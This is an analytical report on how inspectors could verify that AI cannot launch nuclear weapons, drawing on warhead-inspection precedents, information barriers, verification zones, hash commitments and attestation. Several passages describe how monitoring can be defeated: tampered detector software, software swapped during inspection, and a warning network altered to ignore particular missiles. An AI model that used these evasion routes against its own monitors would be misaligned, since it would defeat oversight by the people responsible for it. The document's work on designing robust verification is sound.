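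In 2004 Brazil, which has not accepted the Additional Protocol, put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it wanted to protect its own design. Inspectors needed to know how much uranium the plant enriched and to what level. After months of argument, Brazil kept the centrifuges covered but let inspectors see the pipes and valves that led in and out. Inspectors could then account for the uranium without seeing the machines, because any uranium that enters a centrifuge must either come out or stay inside.

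Baker finds no known major failure of IAEA inspections in states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, though undiscovered violations would not appear in that record. Nuclear-armed states have accepted much weaker versions of the protocol. The American version lets the United States exclude activities of direct significance to national security, which would presumably cover its whole nuclear command system. The protocol is therefore a poor precedent for letting inspectors into a command post, although it is a good one for protecting a company's sensitive technology.

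### Counting neutrons at Soviet missile bases

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which brought them closer to working nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union kept the missiles in sealed canisters and did not want to open the canisters or reveal how its warheads worked.

The two sides agreed to use a neutron counter outside the canister. A gamma-ray detector could have revealed which materials the warheads contained. The neutron counter showed only how many neutrons reached each measuring point, which was enough to tell the two missiles apart. Fujimoto and Benz note that the method also caused little disruption at the bases.

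An X-ray machine, which was a more revealing instrument, caused more trouble. The treaty allowed American inspectors to use it on missile canisters leaving a factory at Votkinsk. In March 1990, while the two sides were still arguing over how to operate it, Soviet officials sent out three missiles without letting the Americans scan them.

### Showing a light instead of a measurement

A treaty that limited warheads instead of missiles would need a better test than a neutron count, because a host could imitate the count with another neutron source. A gamma-ray spectrum, which records how many rays arrive at each energy, is harder to fake, but it can reveal what the warhead is made of. Governments fear that revealing this information would weaken their deterrent. Many experts also argue that the NPT forbids them to share it, according to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with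 Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026).

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as yes or no. It can check whether an object has agreed properties, such as containing more than a certain amount of plutonium (the attribute method), or compare the object with a reference measurement of a genuine warhead (the template method). The template method is faster and can use a simpler detector, but somebody has to store the reference measurement, which is itself secret.

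From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA looked for ways to let the agency check plutonium from weapons while keeping its exact form classified. For this project, called the Trilateral Initiative, American researchers built an attribute device that tested six properties. Four computers collected data from the detectors and a fifth combined the results (Kütt and Glaser, 2019, *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*). The initiative ended without a working inspection system.

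Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007, the first of its kind between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a 2009 exercise in which they swapped roles to avoid revealing real weapon secrets. Norway played Torland, a nuclear-armed state that was dismantling a bomb called Odin, and British experts played the inspectors. A piece of radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium.

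The information barrier was a gamma-ray detector connected to a box with two lights. Green meant the declared material was in the container, and red meant it was missing or there was too little of it. The box deleted its data as soon as it showed the result.

The hosts also controlled what inspectors carried and wrote. Inspectors had to hand over their phones and watches and walk through a metal detector. They took notes on numbered pads, which the hosts collected and checked. The hosts supplied the equipment and took the measurements while the inspectors watched. To stop the hosts from swapping the seals on containers, the inspectors stuck glitter on each seal in a random pattern and photographed it. They later compared the photographs on their own computers in a separate room.

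The light was green all four times, and both teams were highly confident that they had met their obligations. But inspectors sometimes outnumbered the hosts' staff and had the chance to take measurements unsupervised. A more basic problem was that none of the checks could show that the object had been an Odin bomb. The British and Norwegian experts called this the "initialization problem" and did not solve it.

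*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, describes a second exercise in 2010. This time Britain was the host, at its nuclear weapons laboratory, with instructions to put security first. It withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made. So although the Norwegian inspectors were allowed into the building, they could not identify routes by which someone might remove material, or judge whether the host could fool the radiation detector. Confidence in the process was easily disrupted in an American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011, according to FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

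The British-Norwegian team later built a device that checks whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium is above an agreed threshold. The team tested the device on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012 and, after improving its accuracy, on reference samples in 2014. The two governments still described it as a research tool that would be hard to use in a real inspection.

### Can both sides trust the equipment?

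With an information barrier, inspectors have to trust a box's indicator light instead of seeing the measurement themselves. The host must check that the box leaks no secrets, which specialists call certification, and the inspector must check that the light shows the correct result, which is called authentication. The two conflict in practice because each side wants time alone with the equipment, which would also give it a chance to tamper with it.

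Under New START, inspectors who brought their own neutron counters had to send the equipment to the host country 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours examining it and partly taking it apart with an inspector present, and kept it in storage between inspections. The inspectors mainly checked that the counters still responded to a known radioactive source. They did little to look for tampering with the counters' software, according to Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*. The counters had a limited job, mostly confirming that objects on missiles and bombers were not nuclear, and a device that examines warheads would need much stricter checks.

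Kütt and Glaser write that after thirty years of research, no inspection device had satisfied both sides. They blame a lack of trust in the electronics. One American prototype ran a version of Windows XP, and modern processors have billions of transistors, far too many for an inspector to check.

### A detector built on an Apple computer

Kütt and Glaser built their information barrier around an Apple IIe home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has only 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed the chip and mapped its complete circuit. A chip this slow has little capacity for hidden functions. It is also implausible that someone in the 1970s planted a flaw in it to defeat a future inspection device.

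The device uses the template method. A standard detector turns each gamma ray into an electrical pulse, and a newly built card converts the height of the pulse into a number. The computer records 262,144 pulses, sorts them by energy into 256 channels and merges these into 12 broad groups. It then compares the groups with the template:

**χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ**

Mᵢ is the number of pulses from the inspected object in group i, Tᵢ is the number in the template, and Σ means the sum over all 12 groups. If the template has 10,000 pulses in one group, an object with 10,100 adds 100² / 10,000 = 1 to the total, which is normal random variation. An object with 11,000 adds 100, which is as high as the pass mark Kütt and Glaser used.

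The program was tested with a cobalt source as the genuine object and the same source with a little radioactive caesium nearby as the fake. Each was measured 150 times, and the scores for the two were clearly separate. At the radiation rate expected in a real inspection, one measurement would take two to three minutes. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes, so both sides could read all of it.

Kütt and Glaser's experiment shows that a very simple computer can do the calculation, but they used small laboratory sources, so it does not show that the device can tell real warheads from good fakes. The argument about the chip's age applies only if the chip is old, and a company still makes the 6502. Inspectors would therefore have to confirm the chip's age or compare its circuits with the known design, perhaps with a powerful X-ray microscope.

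*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that uses no software. It has about 500 simple electronic parts, such as resistors and individual transistors, which an inspector can X-ray or take apart. The device sends neutrons through an object and counts those that arrive within agreed intervals. Only 15 of the parts handle the raw signal, which might contain secrets. In a test, the ratio between two counts was about 0.37 for enriched uranium and about 0.48 for depleted uranium, a difference far too large to be chance. The drawback of this simplicity is that changing what the device measures means physically adjusting or rebuilding the circuit. The paper also leaves open how to authenticate the detector, cables and power supply around it.

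One recommendation is for the inspecting side to supply several copies of the equipment. The host takes all but two apart and uses those two for the inspection. If the inspector supplied ten copies and rigged two, there would be only a 1 in 45 chance that both rigged copies were used. However, a single rigged copy would have a 1 in 5 chance of being used, and one may be enough if its purpose is to record secrets.

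### Catching tampered software

Vavrek and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of Wisconsin used fuzz testing to check more complicated equipment. In fuzz testing, a tester gives a program random inputs and watches how it behaves. Here, the inspector runs a secret series of random settings through the equipment before handing it to the host and repeats the series after getting it back. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, someone may have tampered with the equipment.

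Researchers tried this on a gamma-ray detector connected to an ordinary small computer. In the first simulated attack, the host removes 10% of a weapon's nuclear material and alters the software to hide the loss. The altered software duplicates about 10% of the recorded gamma rays, but only between 2 and 3 pm on the day of the inspection. The host changes a mathematical library that the measuring program uses, not the program itself, so a check of the program's hash would find nothing wrong.

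The researchers used the altered equipment to make 100 thirty-second measurements of a caesium source, with the computer's clock set to random times between 1 and 4 pm. Of the 100 results, 38 crossed the alarm threshold, because about a third of the random times fell within the hour when the attack was active. When the researchers repeated the series on untouched equipment, no result crossed the threshold.

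The second attack adjusted the number of gamma rays towards the total the inspector expected. Random detector settings exposed it in 70 of 100 measurements, though the untouched equipment also produced one apparent false alarm. The researchers had raised the threshold for this test, probably because changes in the surroundings had shifted the readings.

An attacker who knew about the method could write software that cheats only when it detects plutonium or weapons-grade uranium, so tests with caesium would never trigger it. Vavrek and colleagues suggest testing with uranium and plutonium instead, which would be harder to arrange. They also expect the method to be less useful for information barriers, because a device that shows only a light gives the inspector very few results to compare. They present the method as one of many tools that could make cheating harder and more expensive.

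### What carries over to software

The procedures for managing inspectors are easy to apply to AI inspections. In the fictional six-part command system, the host could cover the screens in the command post, escort the inspectors and check their notes while they traced the cables between the language model and the order system. The host's duty to answer inspectors another way when it withholds something would be just as useful.

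Information barriers partly apply to AI systems. Inspectors could use a box that compares the hash of the order system's program with a reference hash and shows a green light if they match or a red light if they don't. This would extend the template method to software without revealing the code.

The initialization problem is worse for software. To get a genuine reference warhead, inspectors could pick one at random from a deployed missile, because a state that put fakes on its missiles would weaken its own deterrent for as long as the deception lasted. But a state would lose almost nothing by swapping its software during an inspection.

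The box would also depend on the computer it was inspecting, which, if compromised, could give the box a clean copy of the program. In a warhead inspection, the host cannot change the energies of the gamma rays that plutonium gives off. Unless the box read the storage directly, inspectors would have to authenticate the host's computer as well as the box. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) presents a way to compare objects without recording their secrets, but it too relies on radiation passing through a physical object.

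Physical methods are also much better at showing that something is absent. The inspectors in Norway could sweep a room for radiation and seal it, and those at Resende could account for uranium by watching the pipes. No instrument can show that AI is absent in the same way. The weakness of fuzz testing also applies to AI. If someone had altered the neural network in the warning software to ignore missiles with a particular heat pattern, random tests would be unlikely to include that pattern.

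Kütt and Glaser's approach may be most useful if the host applies it to its own equipment. Checking a code and sending an order take little computing power, so a state could build its order system around a processor as simple as the 6502. An Apple IIe, which uses that type of processor, normally has at most 128 kilobytes of memory, while a large language model can take up a terabyte. If inspectors confirmed that the order system contained only such a processor and a similar amount of memory, they would know that no such model was running on it, whatever the software. They would still have to check that the program waited for a person, since even a 6502 could send the order on a timer.

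## Could inspectors examine only the parts that release a weapon?

Most of the secrets in a nuclear command system are in its sensors, warning software and decision support, but a promise of human control depends mostly on what can make the launcher fire. In *AI Verification* (2021), Matthew Mittelsteadt proposed that inspectors examine only the parts that a weapon uses to apply force, and treat everything else as if it contained AI. He was writing about machines such as military drones, not nuclear command systems, and called his ideas "possibilities, not answers". Engineers would still have to test whether they work.

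### Open zones and closed zones

Mittelsteadt disputes the assumption, usual among sceptics, that inspectors would need all of a machine's software because any file they did not see might contain an AI that controls the weapon. He replies that a machine is a collection of subsystems, most with their own programs. A drone has separate subsystems for navigation, fuel and releasing weapons, and an operating system coordinates them. He expects governments to refuse access to the operating system, so inspectors would have to manage without it.

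Under his plan, governments first agree which functions humans must control. The subsystems that perform these functions become verification zones, which the host opens to inspectors. The rest of the machine stays closed as a quarantine zone, and inspectors presume that it contains AI until the host proves otherwise. Inspectors then read the code or examine the hardware of each verification zone to find out where its instructions come from. If an instruction could come from a quarantine zone, they treat the function as one that AI could control. The function passes if every instruction comes from a person or from an open part without AI.

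This presumption means the host doesn't have to prove that its closed software contains no AI, which Herbert Lin considers close to impossible. A host that fails the inspection can cut the connection that caused the failure or open another part to inspectors. But an honest host can fail too. If a drone's weapon release takes a signal from a closed but ordinary altitude sensor, inspectors have to treat the drone as if it were under AI control.

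Closed subsystems often need to communicate with open ones. Mittelsteadt would route everything they send through a verification checkpoint, a short program that checks who sent an instruction and whether that sender is allowed to give it. Inspectors can then concentrate on that program. Some checkpoints would accept instructions only from a person. Others, which he calls "centaur checkpoints", would accept some instructions from an AI and refuse the rest. For example, a navigation AI could send coordinates to the weapon but could not tell it to fire.

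A centaur checkpoint of this kind would be a mistake in a nuclear order system because software could choose the target, leaving a person to decide only whether to strike. The host could still say that a human had authorised the launch.

Mittelsteadt concedes that few existing machines could pass such an inspection. Their subsystems are too closely connected to separate easily, and forcing every instruction through one point could slow them down. He expects governments to introduce zones gradually, as they build new systems. For comparison, he notes that the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and was still working towards a 2023 deadline for destroying its stockpile. Governments could also agree on standard zones, label the parts and keep their most secret technology out of anything they plan to open to inspectors.

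He also accepts that showing code to outsiders makes a system easier to attack, and that states will not redesign their weapons unless they want an agreement. A redesign could be well timed for NC3, since the United States is already modernising its command system, but nobody has published an NC3 design with zones.

### Following an order back from the missile

In the fictional six-part command system, the host would open the order system and the launcher (parts 5 and 6) and close the sensors, warning software and decision support (parts 1 to 3). Part 4 is the leader, so inspectors examine only the keypad the leader uses. An order travels from the leader to the missile, but it is easier to trace it in the other direction:

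1. Inspectors start at the circuit that ignites the missile's engine and list every wire and radio receiver that can affect it.
2. They check that the launcher ignores any order without a valid authentication, and any old order that someone sends again.
3. They go to the order system, which holds the key that authenticates orders, and list everything connected to it.
4. They check that its program sends an order only after the correct code arrives from the keypad.
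5. They open the keypad to confirm that only a person pressing the keys can enter a code, and that no cable or radio link joins it to the screen showing the AI's summary.

If the launcher accepts only authenticated orders, inspectors do not have to trace the route an order takes to reach it, which may run hundreds of kilometres through relay stations that the host wants to keep closed. An AI in a relay station could delay or block an order, but could not forge one without the key.

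A real inspection would probably turn up more connections than the designers drew. The following examples are invented.

| Connection | What is at the other end | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keypad to order system | A person | Passes |
| Update port on the order system | A technician's laptop from a closed part | Fails unless the host seals the port and lets inspectors check each update |
| Alert signal to the order system | Warning software, presumed to contain AI | Fails if the signal can change which orders the program accepts |
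| Status reports from the order system | A closed network | Passes if nothing can come back the same way |
| Radio receiver at the silo | A command aircraft that takes over if the command post is lost | Undecided until inspectors examine the aircraft's order system |

The radio receiver has a real counterpart in the American Minuteman force, whose crews can launch missiles from an aircraft if the underground control centres stop working. Inspectors who list every input to a launcher therefore learn about the host's backup arrangements, which would be useful to an attacker. Mittelsteadt assumes that a state can keep its top-secret technology out of the zones it opens to inspectors. That is plausible for a drone's bomb release, but in a nuclear launcher even the existence of a connection may be secret.

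As a compromise, the host could show inspectors that the receiver rejects unauthenticated orders, but not let them examine the aircraft. The inspectors would then know that something else holds a valid key, but not whether a person controls it.

If every connection passes, the inspection strongly supports claim (a), that no AI can send an order to the launcher. It supports only part of claim (b), that no order leaves without human authorisation, because the inspectors know that an order needs a code from the keypad but not who has the code. They can also confirm that parts 5 and 6 contain the declared software on the day of the visit, which is the part of claim (d) that matters most for a launch.

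The inspection provides no evidence for claim (c), on the declared roles of AI in warning and decision support, because inspectors never look at those parts. Giving up that evidence is reasonable because, in the earlier worked example, inspection could be worth its military disadvantages for the order system but not for the warning software.

### Looking for AI chips

Inspectors could also look for AI chips instead of examining software. These chips perform many calculations at once, use less precise numbers, keep memory close to the processor and have special circuits for multiplying large grids of numbers. Mittelsteadt considers AI unlikely to control an open part that contains no such chip and has no connection to a closed part. He recommends this as a first check, to decide which parts need closer attention. Looking at circuit boards reveals less than reading code, so a host might even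 let inspectors search a whole machine.

He concedes that ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly. He argues that this hardly matters for large drones and vehicles, because they have to react in a fraction of a second and a military that spends millions on one will install fast chips.

That argument does not apply to a command post, because the language model in part 3 has to produce one page of text rather than steer an aircraft. A small model on an ordinary desktop processor can write several words a second, so a 400-word summary would take a minute or two, which would be slow but usable even in a short crisis. The absence of AI chips is therefore weak evidence that a command post does not use AI for decision support.

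Mittelsteadt also warns that AI chips come in many forms and may be hard to recognise, and that improvements in ordinary processors could undermine the method. The second warning was justified. Many processors for laptops and phones now include circuits designed for AI, so an inspector who finds one cannot conclude that the host is using AI.

The method works better for the order system because the host can choose hardware too simple to run a language model, such as the processor in Kütt and Glaser's radiation detector.

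### Listening to the circuits

An inspection shows what software a machine contained that day, but the host can change it afterwards. Mittelsteadt discusses several ways to detect such changes. Two of them, hashing the code and scrambling it so that people cannot read it, require a copy or fingerprint of the program. A third uses the faint radio waves that electronic circuits emit, known as Van Eck radiation after Wim van Eck, who showed in 1985 that a modified television could pick up the picture on a computer screen from outside the building.

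After a successful inspection, the host would let inspectors attach a sensor to the machine. The sensor would record the patterns that the approved software produces and store them as a kind of dictionary. From then on, it would compare each new pattern with the dictionary and alert the inspectors if one did not match. They would then return to find out what had changed.

The sensor would not reveal what the new software does, because computers run several programs at once, so their emissions overlap, and instructions differ between types of processor. Mittelsteadt sees this as an advantage, since the sensor could detect a change without exposing the code.

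Mittelsteadt bases his optimism on research by Haider Adnan Khan and colleagues, funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a similar method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. The experiments used small devices such as a syringe pump and a robotic arm. These are a fair stand-in for the order system, which also runs a short program over and over. The results are much weaker evidence about a language model, whose emissions would vary with every report it read. Mittelsteadt admits that neural networks need separate study and that chips' emissions change as they age. Power lines, radar jamming and other stray fields could also interfere with the sensor.

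Even a sensor that is wrong only once in a million comparisons would raise a false alarm about every twelve days if it made one comparison a second. Inspectors would have to return to a nuclear command post each time or start ignoring the alarms.

The sensor also detects software only while it is running. A hidden instruction to launch after an attack might do almost nothing in peacetime, so its emissions could be too weak to notice until it was too late to respond.

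The host's more serious worry is that the sensor might pick up other secrets. Researchers have extracted secret keys from chips by measuring their emissions, and the order system holds the key that authenticates launch orders. Militaries shield such equipment for this reason, and the sensor would have to sit inside the shield. It may be the least intrusive of Mittelsteadt's methods on a drone, as he suggests, but a government seems unlikely to accept what would be a foreign listening device next to a launch computer.

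### When a person only passes on the machine's advice

Suppose the language model recommends the second of its three responses, and the leader types in the code ninety seconds later without asking any questions. The inspectors trace the order to the keypad, find that a person pressed the keys, and pass the system. They would also pass it if the leader had spent an hour arguing with advisers.

A host could deliberately exploit this by giving a junior officer standing orders to enter the code whenever a screen turns red. The officer would then link the AI to the order system without a cable. An agreement could rule this out by specifying who may hold the code, but it could not prevent a leader from always doing what the screen recommends.

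Inspecting only parts 5 and 6 would also leave in place the dangers that Saltini and Pan see even with a human in the loop, such as unnoticed errors.

Governments would have to decide what human control requires beyond a keypress. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the United States and China to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words for different degrees of machine autonomy, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Inspectors could use verification zones to check whether a country meets part of such a definition. If it required the leader to have information from a source other than the AI, the host could make the leader's direct telephone line to the radar crews another verification zone, and inspectors could trace the line without hearing any calls.

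### One-way links and two-person keys

A checkpoint is still software, and inspectors have to trust that it works as written. Physical barriers are easier to check. Pravda.Ru lists several that would separate launch systems from networks running AI: isolation, one-way "data diodes", analogue fuses and mechanical locks that need two keys.

It is unclear who proposed them. Pravda.Ru names no expert, and it credits the South China Morning Post only with the news of the talks between China, Russia and the United States. That report had appeared by 11 November 2026, when Коммерсантъ's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) summarised it. A translation published the next day, ИноСМИ's *Исторический договор* (2026), describes diplomatic bargaining. Working groups had discussed AI in critical weapon systems, and one source called the subject easy to agree on, partly because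 it fitted existing policy. Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, another summary, mentions rules against automated decisions but no hardware.

There is no sign that any of the three governments has proposed these barriers. According to ИноСМИ, Russia refuses commitments that would limit its military's freedom of action. The Bulgarian article *Страх в Китай*, which draws on the New York Times, reports that the leaders did not mention AI in nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen. The barriers use familiar engineering, though, and most would strengthen a zone inspection.

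A data diode is a one-way link that typically sends information as light through a single optical fibre, with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Nothing can travel back, whatever the software does, and inspectors can confirm this by looking at the hardware.

A diode's direction matters a great deal. Pravda.Ru describes diodes that carry intelligence into command centres with a human operator. Such a link stops an attacker in the command centre's network from reaching the sensors. But if it ended at the order system instead of a screen, it would carry instructions from an AI towards the missile, the path inspectors want to exclude. In the example system, a diode should carry status reports out of the order system, and no data link should lead in except from the keypad. A diode also doesn't check the quality of the information it carries, so it can't stop false warnings.

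**Isolated networks.** Mittelsteadt suggests leaving a physical air gap between the parts inspectors may examine and the parts they may not. Inspectors also have to watch for anything people carry across it. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant although the plant's control network had no internet connection. It probably arrived on a USB drive. An order system that never received updates would avoid this risk, but the host could then never repair it.

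Two-person keys make it hard for one person to launch a weapon alone. In an American Minuteman control centre, the launch switches are too far apart for one officer to turn them all. If the switches physically complete a circuit, a program with a stolen code also cannot launch the missiles on its own.

But the officers' job is to check that an order is authentic and then carry it out, not to judge again whether to use nuclear weapons. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training for a missile crew, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. If a leader approves a strike because of an AI's mistake, the order will be authentic and the crew will probably obey it.

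**Non-digital interlocks.** Pravda.Ru does not explain what it means by "analogue fuses". The most useful version would be a break in the firing circuit that only a hand-operated switch can close. Such a switch has no code to read, hash or update, so it avoids most of the problems of inspecting software. Inspectors would still need to seal the circuit or check it repeatedly, because a technician could bypass the switch with a piece of wire.

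Each barrier slows a launch or adds people who have to survive an attack. A state with hundreds of missiles in silos may accept these barriers more easily than one that relies on a few submarines or expects an attack to kill its leaders. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared losing the people at the top of its chain of command, and a rule requiring a particular person to turn a key would have revived that fear.

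### Why counting chips does not help much

Many of the most detailed proposals for verifying AI agreements concern the industry that builds large models. They rely on the fact that training such a model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them, somewhat as they count missiles.

In his 2023 study of nuclear treaties, Baker considers rules on this kind of training that would be checked using mechanisms built into the chips. He draws on a design by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, in which each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was working on. The owner would later give inspectors an account of the whole training run, and they would repeat small parts of the run to check the account against the saved records. Inspectors would also have to make sure that no advanced chips went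 to secret sites, that nobody was running such sites, and that nobody had tampered with the chips at declared sites.

Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors have overcome. Owners may not want to reveal where their data centres are, for example, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. He roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be no more than countries accept for monitoring civilian nuclear material. He advises starting with a limited system that governments can expand later, since every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one.

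In 2025 Baker, Gabriel Kulp and three other researchers published a fuller design with six layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They warned that many of the devices did not exist yet. The design still covers AI that runs on thousands of high-end chips.

Later that year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, drafted a treaty with a far lower limit. It would require governments to monitor any group of connected chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip.

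A command post could stay below even that limit. A language model with a trillion weights fits in the memory of one server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, and a smaller model that only summarises warnings could run on one chip. Baker's cost estimates depend on ordinary commercial chips not providing a loophole, but these chips do provide one for decision support.

Satellites would not help either. The largest data centres use hundreds of megawatts and need cooling equipment that is visible from space, but a server with eight chips uses only about ten kilowatts, which a military bunker's existing generators and air conditioning could support.

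Random sampling is much less likely to find a small installation than a large one. Suppose a country has a million AI chips and inspectors examine a random sample. If a forbidden training run uses 10,000 chips, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If a command post uses eight chips, inspectors would need a sample of about 312,000 for the same chance. The calculation assumes that the military has declared its chips, which is unlikely.

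Inspectors who already know which command post to visit do not need a national register of chips. They would still have to find out what the eight chips were for, and counting them would not help, because the number would be the same whether the model summarised missile warnings or maintenance reports. Monitoring the training would not have helped either, because a company could have trained the model for ordinary customers, complying with every rule, before the military copied it onto a server.

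## Can a state prove facts about its software without showing it?

Even if a host opens only its order system and launcher to inspectors, it still has to let a rival read the program that authenticates launch orders. With cryptography, the host could keep the program secret and give inspectors numbers that let them check whether a particular statement about the program is true. The simplest tool is a fingerprint that any laptop can compute in moments, and the strongest is a proof that can take a data-centre chip minutes to compute. The tools differ in what the host reveals, what the inspectors learn and whom each side has to trust.

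### Committing to a program with a hash

Hashes, the short fingerprints that let inspectors compare files, work on data of any length. Mittelsteadt, for example, runs all 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis through a common function called SHA-256 and gets 64 characters. Changing one letter would give a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a text from its SHA-256 hash, or to find two texts with the same hash.

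Suppose that the fictional state wants to commit itself to the software m in its order system. It picks a long random number r, joins it to the software, and deposits the hash with the inspecting state:

**c = H(r, m)**

On a later visit, the host enters r into an information barrier. The barrier reads the order system's storage, recomputes the hash and shows only whether it equals c.

The random number r stops inspectors from working out m by guessing. Suppose m were a settings file, and inspectors knew everything in it except how many minutes a crew waits before assuming that headquarters is gone. They could hash sixty versions of the file and see which one matched. With 256 random bits mixed in, they would have to guess those too. The host has to keep r secret after the visit for the same reason.

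A deposited hash reveals almost nothing except the date it was deposited. A match proves that the program is the same one but doesn't prove that it behaves well, so hashes are useful mainly for a program that someone has already examined. As with warheads, both sides have to trust the device, and the inspectors also have to trust the hash function.

A single hash forces the host to show all of its software or none of it. If the software has 1,024 modules and inspectors need to read only the one that checks the launch code, the host can use a hash tree instead:

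1. The host commits to each module separately, with its own random number. This gives 1,024 hashes.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512. It repeats this until one hash is left, which takes ten rounds because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. It deposits this last hash, called the root.
3. To open one module, the host hands over the module, its random number and ten further hashes, one for the neighbouring branch at each level.
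4. The inspectors hash the module, join the result to the first neighbour, hash again, and carry on to the top. If they arrive at the deposited root, the module was part of the original software.

The ten hashes total 320 bytes and reveal nothing about the other 1,023 modules. This method works well for checking a module that both sides have agreed to open, but poorly for finding a hidden one that breaks the rules. If there were only one such module, inspectors who opened 50 of the 1,024 at random would have less than a 5% chance of picking it.

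### Keeping up with updates

Every update makes the deposited hash out of date. The host can deposit a new commitment before it installs each version, and include the previous commitment in it:

**c₂ = H(r₂, m₂, c₁)**

With such a chain, the host cannot later insert, remove or reorder a version. If an update changes one module, the tree also lets the host prove, without showing any of the other 1,023 modules, that they are unchanged. The changed module's old and new hashes combine with the same ten neighbouring hashes to give the old and new roots.

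Frequent notices can reveal security weaknesses, though. A hurried update suggests that the host has found a security flaw and that machines not yet updated are open to attack. The host could hide when it updates its software by depositing a commitment every night, since a fresh random number changes the hash even when the software stays the same.

No hash can tell inspectors whether a new version still keeps the promise, so somebody has to examine the changed part again.

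### A sealed declaration

A state can also commit to a list instead of a program. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes a scheme for North Korea, which American negotiators had asked for a full declaration of its nuclear sites. To North Korea, such a declaration would be a target list. Under the scheme, North Korea would write the whole declaration at the start but deposit only the root of a hash tree, which its diplomats could bring to the first meeting on a piece of paper. It would then open the sites one at a time as talks progressed.

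The scheme lays a grid over the country with points about a mile apart, 420 by 360, or 151,200 in all. Every point has its own entry in the tree, even if there is no site there, and 18 hashes are enough to open any entry. If American intelligence suspected an undeclared site, the United States could name the coordinates and North Korea would have to open that entry. The entry would show either that North Korea had declared the site all along or that it had committed itself to the claim that nothing was there, in which case an inspection would follow. However, asking would reveal to North Korea what the United States suspected.

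The same structure would fit claim (c), that the host uses AI in warning and decision support only in declared roles. The host could give every computer in its command system an entry stating which AI model it runs, if any, and for what task. Inspectors could open the entry for one machine and compare it with what they find on that machine. But an entry proves only what the host wrote earlier, and inspectors would have no entry to open for a computer the host left off the list.

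Anyone who can produce two programs with the same hash can cheat by depositing the hash of an honest one and installing the other. Researchers have already produced two different PDF documents with the same hash under an older function, SHA-1. Philippe and colleagues therefore suggest combining several functions so that the result is secure as long as any one of them is, which would let each government choose a function it trusts. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, built a working version that combines functions from an American and a Russian family. Their system keeps a chain of commitments, called a "Warhead Passport", for each warhead and can handle several updates a day. A team that included them showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

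Perry and Zhukov concede that their approach depends entirely on accurate records. They expect both countries to keep accurate warhead databases out of self-interest, because keeping a second, false set of records could lead to a lost weapon. The argument is weaker for software. A military needs to know which version is on its launch computers, but a forbidden program needs no bunker or guards, and the military could leave it out of the records without losing track of anything that endangers it.

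### Scrambled code

Mittelsteadt also discusses obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but people cannot understand it. Inspectors could keep the obfuscated version and compare it with the installed one at every visit.

The method reveals far more than a hash. Mittelsteadt accepts that inspectors could run the scrambled program to learn what it does and could still find flaws in it. He cites a DARPA estimate that undoing the best techniques of the time took about a day's effort. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can scramble every program so that it reveals nothing beyond its outputs.

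Sharing even a perfectly obfuscated copy of the warning software would be a mistake, because a rival with a working copy of the neural network could look for ways to fool it without understanding the code. A hash allows the comparison without this risk, so obfuscation adds little here.

### A computer that reports on itself

Visits are rare, so Mittelsteadt imagines a device on the machine that hashes the code from time to time and broadcasts the result. A host could defeat a simple version of this by recording one broadcast and replaying it after changing the software. Attestation deals with the replay problem by having the computer's own hardware sign a fresh report each time. Many servers and laptops already have the parts for it:

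1. When the computer starts, a small program fixed in the hardware hashes the next program before running it.
2. The result goes into a register that software cannot overwrite. Software can only extend it, so that the new value is the hash of the old value together with the latest result.
3. Each program does the same for the one after it, until the order program is running. The final value depends on every program in the sequence and on their order.
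4. Inspectors send a new random number. The chip signs this number together with the register's value, using a secret key that never leaves the hardware.
5. Inspectors check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compare the value with the one they expect.

Engineers call the first three steps measured start-up. The report reveals the hash and usually the type of chip, and it proves which software the machine loaded when it started. It does not show whether an attacker took over the program later, and it covers settings and data files only if the designers included them.

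A secure enclave extends the idea to secret computations. It is a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot see what happens inside. Two sides that do not trust each other can use one to run a joint test.

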